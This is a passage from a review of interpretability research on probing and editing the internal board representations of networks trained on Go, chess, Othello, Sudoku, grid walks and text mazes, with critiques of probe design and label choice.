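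Probes found the rule-based patterns most easily in early layers and the terms from reviewers' comments most easily in middle to late layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers contain more abstract concepts. The difference could also arise because reviewers comment on moves, and later layers are closer to the network's choice of move. The researchers did not edit the networks, so it is unclear whether either network uses these concepts.

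### Letting a chess engine do the labelling

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, avoided noisy comments by defining every concept as a function of the position. They used the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as mobility and threats, and wrote 116 more functions themselves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They probed its network, a ResNet with 20 blocks, each with an 8 × 8 × 256 output.

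Each probe used all 16,384 activations of a block but was trained on only about 100,000 positions, or six per weight, so McGrath and colleagues added a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. From the tenth block on, the probes could explain over 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Probes became steadily better with each block at detecting a threat of checkmate, while their scores for threats in general and for the balance of material peaked in early blocks and then dropped sharply.

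Some of these global concepts summarise square-level ones, and a probe with so few nonzero weights can have trouble with them. Suppose one channel is active on every square where an enemy queen can be captured. A capture is then possible if the channel is active anywhere on the board, but the probe may use only the squares where queens are most often vulnerable and miss the rest. McGrath and colleagues use this hypothetical case to explain how a probe could score below 1 even if the network contains all the information. Probing each square and checking for any "yes" would avoid the problem. In practice, though, their probes detected possible queen captures with high accuracy.

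An engine's labels are repeatable but not necessarily correct. A score for threats combines which threats exist with how much each is worth, and another engine, or a grandmaster, would weigh them differently. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's estimate of the total score differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often without an exchange. The disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search can handle such sequences, so its evaluation function doesn't have to account for the capture as fully. The probe's apparent errors in these positions may therefore be errors in Stockfish's labels.

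They also explain why they had no obvious edit to try. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so no legal change removes the threat to the queen and leaves everything else the same. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but could produce a state that no real position would cause.

### Human concepts that fade with depth

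Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) again used human labels in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They used 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme, such as knight outposts or control of the centre, and had strong players annotate 240 positions from Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting pieces. Their network, a transformer with 270 million weights, receives the position as a string of text.

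In early layers, probes identified the themes with up to about 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, this had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where 50 is chance. Probes trained on standard chess also did worse on Chess960. For knight outposts, the best method's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that deeper layers represent human concepts less clearly as they focus on choosing a move, and that the network relies on memorised patterns.

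The decline fits some of the AlphaZero results, but McGrath and colleagues offer a milder explanation for theirs. Later layers may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The scores also depend heavily on the probe. Two of the methods read only the token for the chosen move. A third read every token, including that one, yet its best accuracy on standard chess was only 57 to 67 per cent, compared with 77 to 86 for the best method. It had more information, so its low scores must be due to the difficulty of training it. The drop on Chess960 may likewise be because the probes learned features of standard positions, whether or not the network did.

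Human concepts therefore don't appear at a consistent depth. The Go terms were clearest in middle to late layers and the chess themes in early ones, while AlphaZero had some concepts in early layers and others in later ones. The depth may also change with how well the network is playing. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports such a shift in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, without any change to its weights.

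### Which requirements abstraction costs

| Global concept | Source of the label | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban action in *n* steps | Record of the episode | Not tested |
| Partner's corridor | Partner's goal | No lasting change |
| King safety and threats in AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 | Not tested |
| King safety and threats in Leela | Stockfish 8 | More puzzles solved |
| *Sente* and shape in Go | Words in people's comments | Not tested |
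| Chess themes in a text-reading network | Human experts | Not tested |

If a concept belongs to no square, that is enough to make it fail the first requirement for a clean target, a known place. Nearly all these networks preserve the board's layout, but this doesn't narrow the search for such a concept, so researchers have to probe whole layers and compare many of them. These concepts usually also fail the fourth requirement, a known correct effect. The work on Leela still met it because each puzzle has one winning move, which gave the researchers a standard that "king safety" doesn't provide.

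The second requirement, a known unit, is harder to meet for concepts that belong to no square. "The action in four steps" is precise but still seems to be the wrong unit for the Sokoban agent. "Threats" covers several things that a network might store separately.

The third requirement, checkable labels, can be met even for abstract concepts. An episode's record shows what the agent did four steps later as reliably as it shows which way a box moved. Labels become unreliable when nobody can write down what the concept means, as with *sente*, which can happen even on a 19 × 19 grid with a perfect simulator.

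## Does a model that sees only a list of moves represent the board?

Global concepts were often hard to find even in networks with a grid. The opposite test looks for facts about squares in a network without a grid. A transformer that learns a board game from lists of moves receives no picture or array of squares, and none of its layers has the shape of the board. A move to C4 is one token among several dozen, and nothing in the input marks C4 as a neighbour of C5. The rules still determine what stands on every square after any list of moves, so a simulator can label as many positions as a researcher wants.

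### One Othello network, two sets of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The same disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). The trained model's first choice of next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that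 begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then probed the vector at the latest move for the contents of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the model's best layer, but never got below 25 per cent on an untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

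A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their best results across layers were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
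| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but the choice mattered so much because a linear probe cannot convert one set into the other. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then $c = m \cdot t$, with +1 for black. A linear probe on $m$ and $t$ computes a score $am + bt + k$, which should be positive for black and negative for white. Black discs occur when $m$ and $t$ are both +1 or both −1. Adding the scores for those two cases gives $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. White discs occur in the other two cases, whose scores also add up to $2k$, so $k$ must also be negative, which is impossible.

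The size of the failure fits this explanation. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, and a linear probe can easily identify these, because a square is empty exactly when its token hasn't appeared. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would be right on about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76 per cent of squares. The linear probes for colour reached 75.0 per cent in one study and 79.6 per cent in the other.

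A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication that turns "mine" or "yours" into a colour. Its success was good evidence that the activations contain the board, but the probe computed part of the answer itself. A linear probe for colour would also have succeeded if the researchers had trained it only on Black's turns, when "black" and "mine" are the same label.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that which moves are legal depends only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. A network that stores discs as "mine" and "yours" can therefore use the same weights on both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that switch between the two players' moves as the turn changes. Some attend only to earlier moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's.

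### From reading the Othello board to editing it

Li and colleagues had already shown that the model uses its representation of the board. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because attention kept bringing in information from earlier, unedited tokens.

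With the new labels, the same edit takes one vector addition per layer. Nanda and colleagues counted an error whenever the model's predictions left out a legal move or included an illegal one. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors when scored against the altered board. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear probe's direction reduced it to 0.10. Adding a direction worked better for erasing a disc, leaving 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for Li and colleagues' method.

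Some of the probe's high accuracy is easy to achieve. The probe was already right on 90.9 per cent of squares at the earliest layer, probably because many discs still belong to the player who placed them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello model with only one layer. The editing results are therefore more convincing evidence that the model represents the board than the probe's accuracy alone.

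The model also computes more than the board. From about midgame, it often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the model's board representation still worked in endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model may be using both the board and simpler rules at once.

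Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to relying on probes here, because a probe can exploit spurious correlations and a separate probe for each square doesn't show how the squares relate to one another. They trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at the game.

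Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that turns one model's activations into another's, rather than probing for chosen labels. After mapping, the activations were very similar. They also report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching a model's representations to the right positions on a board without paired examples. The similarity between models is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone guessing the right label. But it can't show by itself that the models have the board in common, since they were all trained on the same lists of moves.

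### Removing a chess piece from a list of moves

A model can also learn the board from moves in chess, which has more kinds of pieces than Othello. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* credits Karvonen (2024) with showing that a model trained only on strings of chess moves represents the board and uses that representation.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested how well a model's internal representation of the board can be edited. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million online games played by people and bots. Each move was encoded as two tokens, one for the square a piece leaves and one for the square it reaches. The model's moves were legal 99.9 per cent of the time. A linear probe predicted one of 13 classes for each square (six kinds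 of piece in two colours, or empty) and was most accurate around layers 7 and 8.

In one example, White opens with a pawn to e4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5. The model gave a 75.8 per cent probability to the e4 pawn taking the d5 pawn. Davis and colleagues then used the probe's vectors to move Black's d5 pawn back to d7 and Black's e7 pawn forward to e5, which leaves the e4 pawn without a legal move. After this change, the model gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76 per cent to moving White's d2 pawn.

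For their main test, they took the square the model was most likely to name next and subtracted the probe's vector for the piece standing there, to simulate removing it from the board. They then added up the probability the model gave to tokens that were legal without that piece. This total averaged 88.8 per cent for edits with linear probes and just over 41 per cent for edits based on sparse autoencoders.

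These figures, which Davis and colleagues call success rates, are average probabilities rather than shares of edits that worked. They should be compared with the score for no edit, which is already 41.0 per cent because the model usually gives about 60 per cent of its probability to its most probable square, and most of the rest stays legal when the piece on that square disappears. The unedited model scores 99.7 per cent on the real board, so the linear edits achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement and the sparse-autoencoder edits achieved almost none.

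The effect of the linear edits also depended on their direction. Random vectors of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for the probe's vectors. Davis and colleagues tried adding the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game, which lowered the probability of legal moves to 55 per cent on the current board and 62 per cent on the later one. The result is probably a mixture that fits neither board, because nothing was removed from the original activations.

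The sparse autoencoders were already failing before any editing. Probes on their features identified pieces much less accurately than probes on the original activations. Davis and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoders' training goal, which does nothing to make the features line up with pieces and squares.

They also found evidence of a board without using a probe. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and the model's activations after such lists pointed in more similar directions than activations from unrelated games. Lists that reach the same position usually share many moves, which could account for some of the similarity. But shared moves would not obviously explain why the similarity was modest in early layers and grew to over five standard deviations in some of the deepest.

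### Chess networks with a token for every square

All these facts are stored together in one vector at the latest token. In a network that treats each square as a token, such as the Leela network discussed above, researchers can look for each fact at its own square. A list of moves may not contain a token for h4, because h4 appears only if a piece has moved there.

Leela's designers also chose to mark pieces in its input as the player's or the opponent's, rather than as White or Black, and to always show the board from the side of the player to move. The Othello model had to learn this way of describing the board from its training data, which caused trouble for researchers because they had to discover that the model used it.

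The layout let researchers follow information across the board by patching one square at a time. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* found that in early layers the most important square was the one the researchers had altered in the puzzle, in middle layers it was the destination of the third move, and in late layers it was the destination of the first. It also found that, of the network's 360 attention heads, 22 follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves.

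Leela still represents the solution's later moves at their squares even when it chooses the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the patching and probing on 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer favours the solution but the final layers replace it. Probes could still decode the solution's third move, and patching that move's destination square still affected the odds of the correct first move. Labelling these positions with the move Leela played would have marked a correct probe as wrong. The puzzle's solution is a better label because it comes from the game rather than from the network's behaviour.

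Having one token per square also makes it easier to check what a feature means. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computation of a newer Leela network into sparse features. Each feature is active on particular squares, so they could write a rule for where it should be active and have a program compare those squares with the ones where it was. In the examples below, precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature was active.

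| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square that one's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Lin and colleagues chose which features to include, so the table doesn't show how well a typical feature would perform. They attribute low recall to one concept being split across several features. If they are right, the network uses smaller categories than the one the rule describes, which people find natural.

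In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue that giving each square its own token suits chess better than using a list of moves or writing the board as a line of text. In a line of text, opposite corners of the board are as far apart as two squares can be, although a bishop can travel between them in one move. They also trained sparse features on a network that uses square tokens. Some features were hard to interpret from the positions that activated them most, but became clear once the researchers could see on which squares they were active. They describe these results as preliminary.

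Sparse features may work with square tokens and fail with move tokens, because a vector for one square has far fewer facts to separate than a vector for the whole board. The existing studies don't settle this, since Lin and colleagues and Monroe and colleagues mostly checked whether features were understandable, whereas Davis and colleagues tested whether features could be used to rewrite a board. A fair comparison would use the same chess facts and the same edits in both kinds of network.

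### A Sudoku model organised by rows, columns and boxes

In Othello and chess, it was right to look for facts about individual squares, even if the first labels for them were wrong. Sudoku seems to call for the same approach. The solver has to fill a 9 × 9 grid of cells so that each digit appears once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes an eight-layer transformer trained on 2.7 million puzzles. Its input is again a list, with one token per clue (such as "row 1, column 1 is 5"), a token marking the end of the clues, and then the steps of a solver, including wrong guesses and backtracking. On 150,000 new puzzles, the model filled in 98.4 per cent of cells correctly and solved 97.5 per cent of grids.

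The researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the vector at the token that ends the clues:

| Question | Number of probes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | About 80% correct |
| Could this digit go in this cell? | 729 | All nine digits right for every cell |
| Is this digit present in this row, column or box? | 243 | All correct |

The third question is about a group of cells. To see why it matters, take the cell in row 4, column 7. For a given digit, let $R$, $C$ and $B$ each be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column or box, and 0 if not. The digit is a candidate for the empty cell only if all three are 0, which a linear score can detect:

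$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} - R - C - B.$$

Suppose row 4 contains 1, 5 and 9, column 7 contains 2 and 5, and the box contains 3 and 9. For the digit 4, all three facts are 0, so the score is 0.5 and 4 is a candidate. For 3, only $B$ is 1, so the score is −0.5. For 5, both $R$ and $C$ are 1, so the score is −1.5. The same calculation for every digit leaves 4, 6, 7 and 8 as candidates.

The same facts don't determine which digit is in a filled cell. If the cell contains a 5, $R$, $C$ and $B$ are all 1 for that digit. They are also all 1 if the cell is empty and its row, column and box contain 5s at (4,2), (1,7) and (5,8) respectively. No probe, linear or not, could distinguish these cases using only the three facts.

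Even all 243 facts can fail to determine which cells hold which digits. For example, placing 5s at (1,1) and (2,4) puts a 5 in the same rows, columns and boxes as placing them at (2,1) and (1,4). The model may not need to store the filled digits in this vector, because each clue has its own token earlier in the list that the model can attend to.

The directions of the 729 candidate probes support this account. For a given digit, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the probes for pairs of cells, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If each probe is the sum of three equally long vectors at right angles to each other, one each for the row, column and box, the probes for two cells that share one of the three should have a similarity of 1/3, and those for two cells that share two should have a similarity of 2/3. At layer 6, the averages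 were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to 0 for cells that shared none.

The candidate probes therefore score perfectly even though they are not the basic units. This would matter for editing, because each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others. Adding one cell's candidate vector should also raise the scores for that digit in those 20 cells, by about a third or two-thirds as much as in the edited cell.

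To test whether the model uses the row, column and box facts, the researchers found its next placement in each of 300 puzzles. They then overwrote three directions in the activations so that the digit appeared to be already in the target cell's row, column and box. This changed the model's top prediction in 99 per cent of cases. At layer 4, the original placement's score before conversion to a probability fell by about 25 points from an average of 16.8. The edit usually led the model to a different legal placement rather than disrupting its predictions generally. At layers 3 and 4, the new top prediction was legal on the original board in 73 to 76 per cent of cases.

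Removing single attention heads gave more specific evidence. One head, which attends mainly to columns 4 to 6, was suppressing digits that were already present. When the researchers replaced its output with its average, illegal placements in those columns gained 1.43 points, while illegal placements in other columns lost 0.17.

The last layer again represents individual cells. It contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has a single candidate left, and together they cover all 81 cells. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount, and the right digit wins because earlier layers have already ranked it first. A researcher who looked only for facts about cells would therefore find these neurons but miss how the middle layers represent the board.

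### Position without a board

A model can also represent a location without representing a whole board. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers and recurrent networks to predict the next step of a walker that must reach a fixed endpoint on a grid after 20 steps. The input is a list of up to eight moves (left, right, up or down). The best prediction depends only on where the walker is and how many steps it has taken.

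The transformers compute this in one step. The first attention layer averages one vector per move. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down. After right, right and up, the average is two-thirds of the vector for right plus one-third of the vector for up, or $(x/t,\ y/t) = (2/3,\ 1/3)$. This doesn't depend on the order of the moves. A separate part of the average records the time.

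The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These take in one move at a time and carry a memory forward, as the Sokoban agents do, but their memory has no grid. They predicted the walks about as well as the transformers, and linear probes could recover position and time from both. The researchers then reversed the probe, using position and time to predict the activations. These accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the transformers right after attention, but only 48 to 79 per cent of the variation in the recurrent networks' hidden states.

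A high probe score can therefore hide a difference between architectures. The transformers have a stage that holds almost nothing except position and time, whereas the recurrent networks mix these with other information. An edit aimed at position would probably disturb other information less in the transformers. However, these networks are tiny, and eight moves is a very short history.

Training data can matter as much as architecture. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three transformers of the same design on written walks through 4 × 4 grids. Each cell had a random two-letter name that changed from one example to the next, so a walk might begin "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". One model learned to continue random walks, and by layer 8, linear probes explained about 93 per cent of the variation in the cells' coordinates. The model could still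 complete loops of up to 12 steps when the researchers zeroed the activations of all earlier direction words at that layer or later. Zeroing them in early layers made it fail on all but the shortest loops.

The other two models learned to find shortest paths, but neither developed such a clear map. Both kept relying on the direction words in every layer. The simpler of the two was right every time on its own task, in which the example walk visits all 16 cells once, but failed completely with walks of any other length. Success at a spatial task therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has a map.

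A similar difference appears in Othello. Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 140,000 games by human players instead of 20 million random ones. Nonlinear probes of this model were wrong on at least 9.4 per cent of squares, compared with 1.7 per cent for the model trained on random games. Human games are less varied than random ones, but there were also far fewer of them, so it is unclear which of these caused the higher error rate.

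### What the rules supply and what they leave open

Two of the requirements for a clean target can be met even when the model sees no grid. A program that follows the rules of Othello, chess or Sudoku can label every position. It can also list the legal moves on an altered board, so researchers know in advance what a successful edit should do.

Without a grid, the probe needs separate weights for each square. Nanda and colleagues' probe for the whole Othello board has 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights at each layer, 64 times as many as one probe shared by all squares would need. But the rules of the game can generate unlimited labels, which in effect makes up for the missing layout. They had 3.5 million games for training, and their probes needed only about 100,000 examples.

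In Othello and Sudoku, probes for the most obvious property scored 75 to 80 per cent, which looks like a rough or partial representation. Probes for a slightly different property were nearly perfect on the same network. More labels would not have corrected the original choice of property. The Sudoku researchers say the Othello result led them to try candidates instead of filled digits, so even there the better choice came from a person's guess rather than a general method.

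Reliable labels did help, because they ruled out label errors as an explanation for the first scores. When a program computes every label from the rules, mislabelled examples can't explain why a probe stalls at 80 per cent, so either the probe or the concept must be wrong. With labels taken from Go reviewers' comments, noise alone could explain a mediocre score for *sente*.

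## What can be decoded when a general language model navigates a written grid?

The Othello, chess and Sudoku transformers each learned a single game from many examples. A general language model learns from ordinary text and receives a particular grid only when someone writes it into the prompt. Probing such a model for each cell's contents changes the network but keeps two things that helped in Sokoban, a square-level concept and a simulator.

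### A text maze with one token per cell

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, navigate a grid to a goal one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The prompt showed each grid as text (a hash sign for a wall, an underscore for an open cell, A for the agent and G for the goal), with numbered rows and columns. Each cell was exactly one token. The model wrote out some reasoning before each move.

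The model made optimal moves 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 × 7 boards and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15 × 15 boards. Reflecting or rotating a board made no significant difference. When a board had a key but no door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key.

A program can label every cell of these boards and compute the best move on an altered one, so the labels and the correct effect of an edit are both known. It is much less clear where to probe. Arghal and colleagues read the activations, once before the model's reasoning and once after, at three tokens that the chat format adds around every exchange: the marker that ends the prompt, the marker that opens the reply, and the word "assistant". None of these tokens corresponds to a particular cell, so the probe could find only information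 that attention had already moved there from the rest of the prompt.

### How good are the decoded maps?

The probe received these activations together with the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open, or padding (a position beyond the edge of a smaller board). Running it on every cell produced a map. With activations taken from layer 15 before reasoning, a nonlinear probe labelled about 70 per cent of cells correctly. Its best result was 75.7 per cent, on 11 × 11 boards, where a linear probe reached 39.1 per cent.

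A rule that ignores the activations could also reach 70 per cent accuracy, because the example boards in the prompt have walls all around the edge. The rule calls every edge cell a wall and every inner cell open. On an 11 × 11 board with walls around the edge and none inside, it is right on 119 of 121 cells. In a typical maze of that size, with 25 rooms joined by 24 gaps, it is right on 87 cells, or 72 per cent.

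The trained probe loses some of this easy accuracy because the researchers repeated the rarer classes in its training data until all five were equally common. As a result, it found the true goal cell in 83 to 99 per cent of cases and the true agent cell in 72 to 100 per cent, depending on board size, but it also labelled several nearby cells "goal" or "agent". It missed walls more often.

The decoded positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence that the model has a map. The cell Arghal and colleagues decoded as most likely for each was, on average, less than two squares from the true position, even on 15 × 15 boards. Always guessing the centre would be off by about 6.5 squares if positions were spread evenly over the inner cells. The model evidently still encoded the approximate locations of both at the end of the prompt.

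The probes never read the cells' own tokens, so their poor results for walls don't show that the model lacks a detailed map. The model can attend back to those tokens to check for a wall, so there is little need for it to copy the whole maze into the last few tokens of the prompt. Probing each cell's own token would be closer to what Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, but still not the same, because this kind of language model can attend only to earlier tokens. The activations at a cell in the top row therefore can't include information about the rows below.

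### Why the linear probe was bound to fail

Arghal and colleagues take the gap between 39.1 per cent and the nonlinear probe's score as a sign that the model stores the board nonlinearly. The design of the probe offers a simpler explanation. If $h$ stands for the activations and $(x, y)$ for the cell, the linear probe's score for class $c$ is

$$s_c(h, x, y) = w_c \cdot h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c.$$

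All cells of a board share the same $h$, so the activations raise or lower the score for "agent" by the same amount in every cell. Only the coordinates can make one cell score higher than another, and they do so in the same way on every board.

Two boards are enough to show the problem. On board 1 the agent is at cell P and cell Q is open, and on board 2 it is the other way round. Let $D$ be the score for "agent" minus the score for "open". A correct probe needs $D$ to be positive for P on board 1 and for Q on board 2, and negative for Q on board 1 and for P on board 2. But the formula makes the two sums equal:

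$$D(h_1, P) + D(h_2, Q) = D(h_1, Q) + D(h_2, P).$$

Each side includes each board's activations once and each cell's coordinates once, so the two sides are equal. The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. The linear probe would therefore fail even if the agent's row and column were each stored along a straight line. Linear probes for the colour of an Othello disc failed for the same reason.

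Arghal and colleagues don't specify whether they entered the coordinates as two plain numbers or as a longer code, such as one with an entry for each cell. The argument holds either way, because a linear probe doesn't multiply an appended position code by the activations. A nonlinear probe can do that multiplication in its hidden layer. Separate linear probes for each cell, like those for Othello, would also avoid the problem, since each cell would have its own weights on $h$. An even simpler test would be to train a linear probe to predict the agent's row and column as two numbers.

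One comparison the researchers ran doesn't have this flaw. They trained probes to predict the length of the shortest path to the goal, a single number for the whole board that needs no coordinates. The linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one. Its $R^2$ (the share of the variation it explained) was 0.42 before the model reasoned, against 0.40 for the nonlinear probe, and 0.47 against 0.36 afterwards. The nonlinear probe had a slightly smaller average error, but both were off by about three steps. The model might still store some of the board nonlinearly, but the 39.1 per cent does not establish that.

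### What changes after the model reasons

The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75 per cent before reasoning to about 60 per cent after it, while the probes became better at decoding the next move. To test for plans, Arghal and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next ten moves all at once from the same three tokens. The best, with two layers, got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after. For five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better results, with the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases and the first seven in 3.8 per cent.

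The decoder got five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. However, a decoder could easily beat random guessing by learning that a path through a maze often continues in the same direction. The researchers also worried that the decoder might solve the maze itself. They argue against this because a four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one, but with only 3,000 training runs, the larger decoder may have been harder to train.

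The 66.5 per cent is surprisingly low, given that the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning and gives it a probability close to 1. The probe misses a third of these moves, probably because the model doesn't have to hold its choice in those three tokens. It can look back at its written reasoning when it names the move.

Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real board were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model's moves were sometimes based on an incorrect representation of the maze. This interpretation needs a comparison with maps containing random errors of the same size, because moving the goal by a square or two will often make a wrong move look right. At every board size, the real board predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded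 map did. The decoded maps did better when the researchers accepted a move that suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but this looser standard would raise almost any map's score.

### Patching one layer changes nothing

To test whether the model uses the information the probes decode, the researchers made pairs of 7 × 7 boards that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They then patched the model by copying activations from one run into the other at all the grid tokens, at only the cells that differed, or at the template tokens before and after reasoning. Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the move in 456 attempts. The move changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer.

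The successful patches are weak evidence about where the model stores its map. Replacing the activations at the grid tokens in every layer is nearly the same as giving the model the other board. Patching every layer at the token just before the answer copies in the last layer's activations from the other run, which already contain that run's choice of move.

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the failures that the information is spread over many layers, so that no single layer controls the move. Alternatively, later tokens may have restored the original information, much as attention to unedited moves did in Othello, or the reasoning text may have mentioned the original positions. Whatever the reason, editing these activations gave much less control over behavior than editing the Sokoban agent's, where adding a vector at a few squares was enough to redirect a box.

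### Six ways to write the same board

Using one token per cell prevents the tokenizer from merging neighbouring cells, a problem specific to text. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), models searched for words in a grid of letters. Each letter had its own token when spaces separated them, but without spaces the tokenizer joined neighbouring letters into chunks, and accuracy dropped more steeply as the grid grew.

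Even when tokenization causes no problems, the model receives the grid as a single sequence of tokens, so it has to infer from the line breaks that one cell is directly below another. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proposes supplying each token's position directly, as a row number counted from the line breaks before it and a column number counted from the start of its line.

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, measured how much the written form matters. The task was to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid without obstacles in at most ten moves. Six prompts gave the same information in different ways:

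| Type | Versions |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | JSON, a standard data format; chess notation |
| Drawn grid | Symbols; words |
| Prose | Description by row; description by column |

Six models from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 90 billion parameters, did best with coordinates. The difference was largest for the middle-sized models. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66 per cent of trials with JSON coordinates, but only 30 per cent with the grid of symbols, its best result without coordinates. The largest model succeeded in 98 per cent of trials with JSON, and the two largest models both exceeded 74 per cent with every format.

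Coordinates probably help because the model can compare numbers without reconstructing the board. If the agent is in column 1 and the goal is in column 4, for example, the model can work out from those two numbers that it should go right. This would not help in every task. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, rewriting the letter grid as rows, columns and values brought no significant improvement. Listing which cells are connected can also help. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 per cent of 5 × 5 mazes when the prompt gave such a list, and 34 per cent when it showed the maze as a grid.

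Martorell then probed the 8-billion-parameter model to see whether it represents the board the same way for all six forms. For each form and layer, a linear model predicted the full position of the agent and the goal from activations averaged over all prompt tokens. These linear models worked best on the form they were trained on. On a different form they usually did much worse than always guessing the average, though the drop was smaller between forms of the same type.

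The test is too harsh for this result to establish that the model has a separate map for each form. Prompts with different wording produce different average activations, and this constant shift can ruin a linear prediction even when the directions for the agent's position are the same. Subtracting each form's average first would remove the shift. Each form also had only 50 trials of 3 to 10 steps, so a linear model with 4,096 weights per output had at most 500 examples to learn from. Every linear model fitted its training data perfectly, as expected with more weights than examples.

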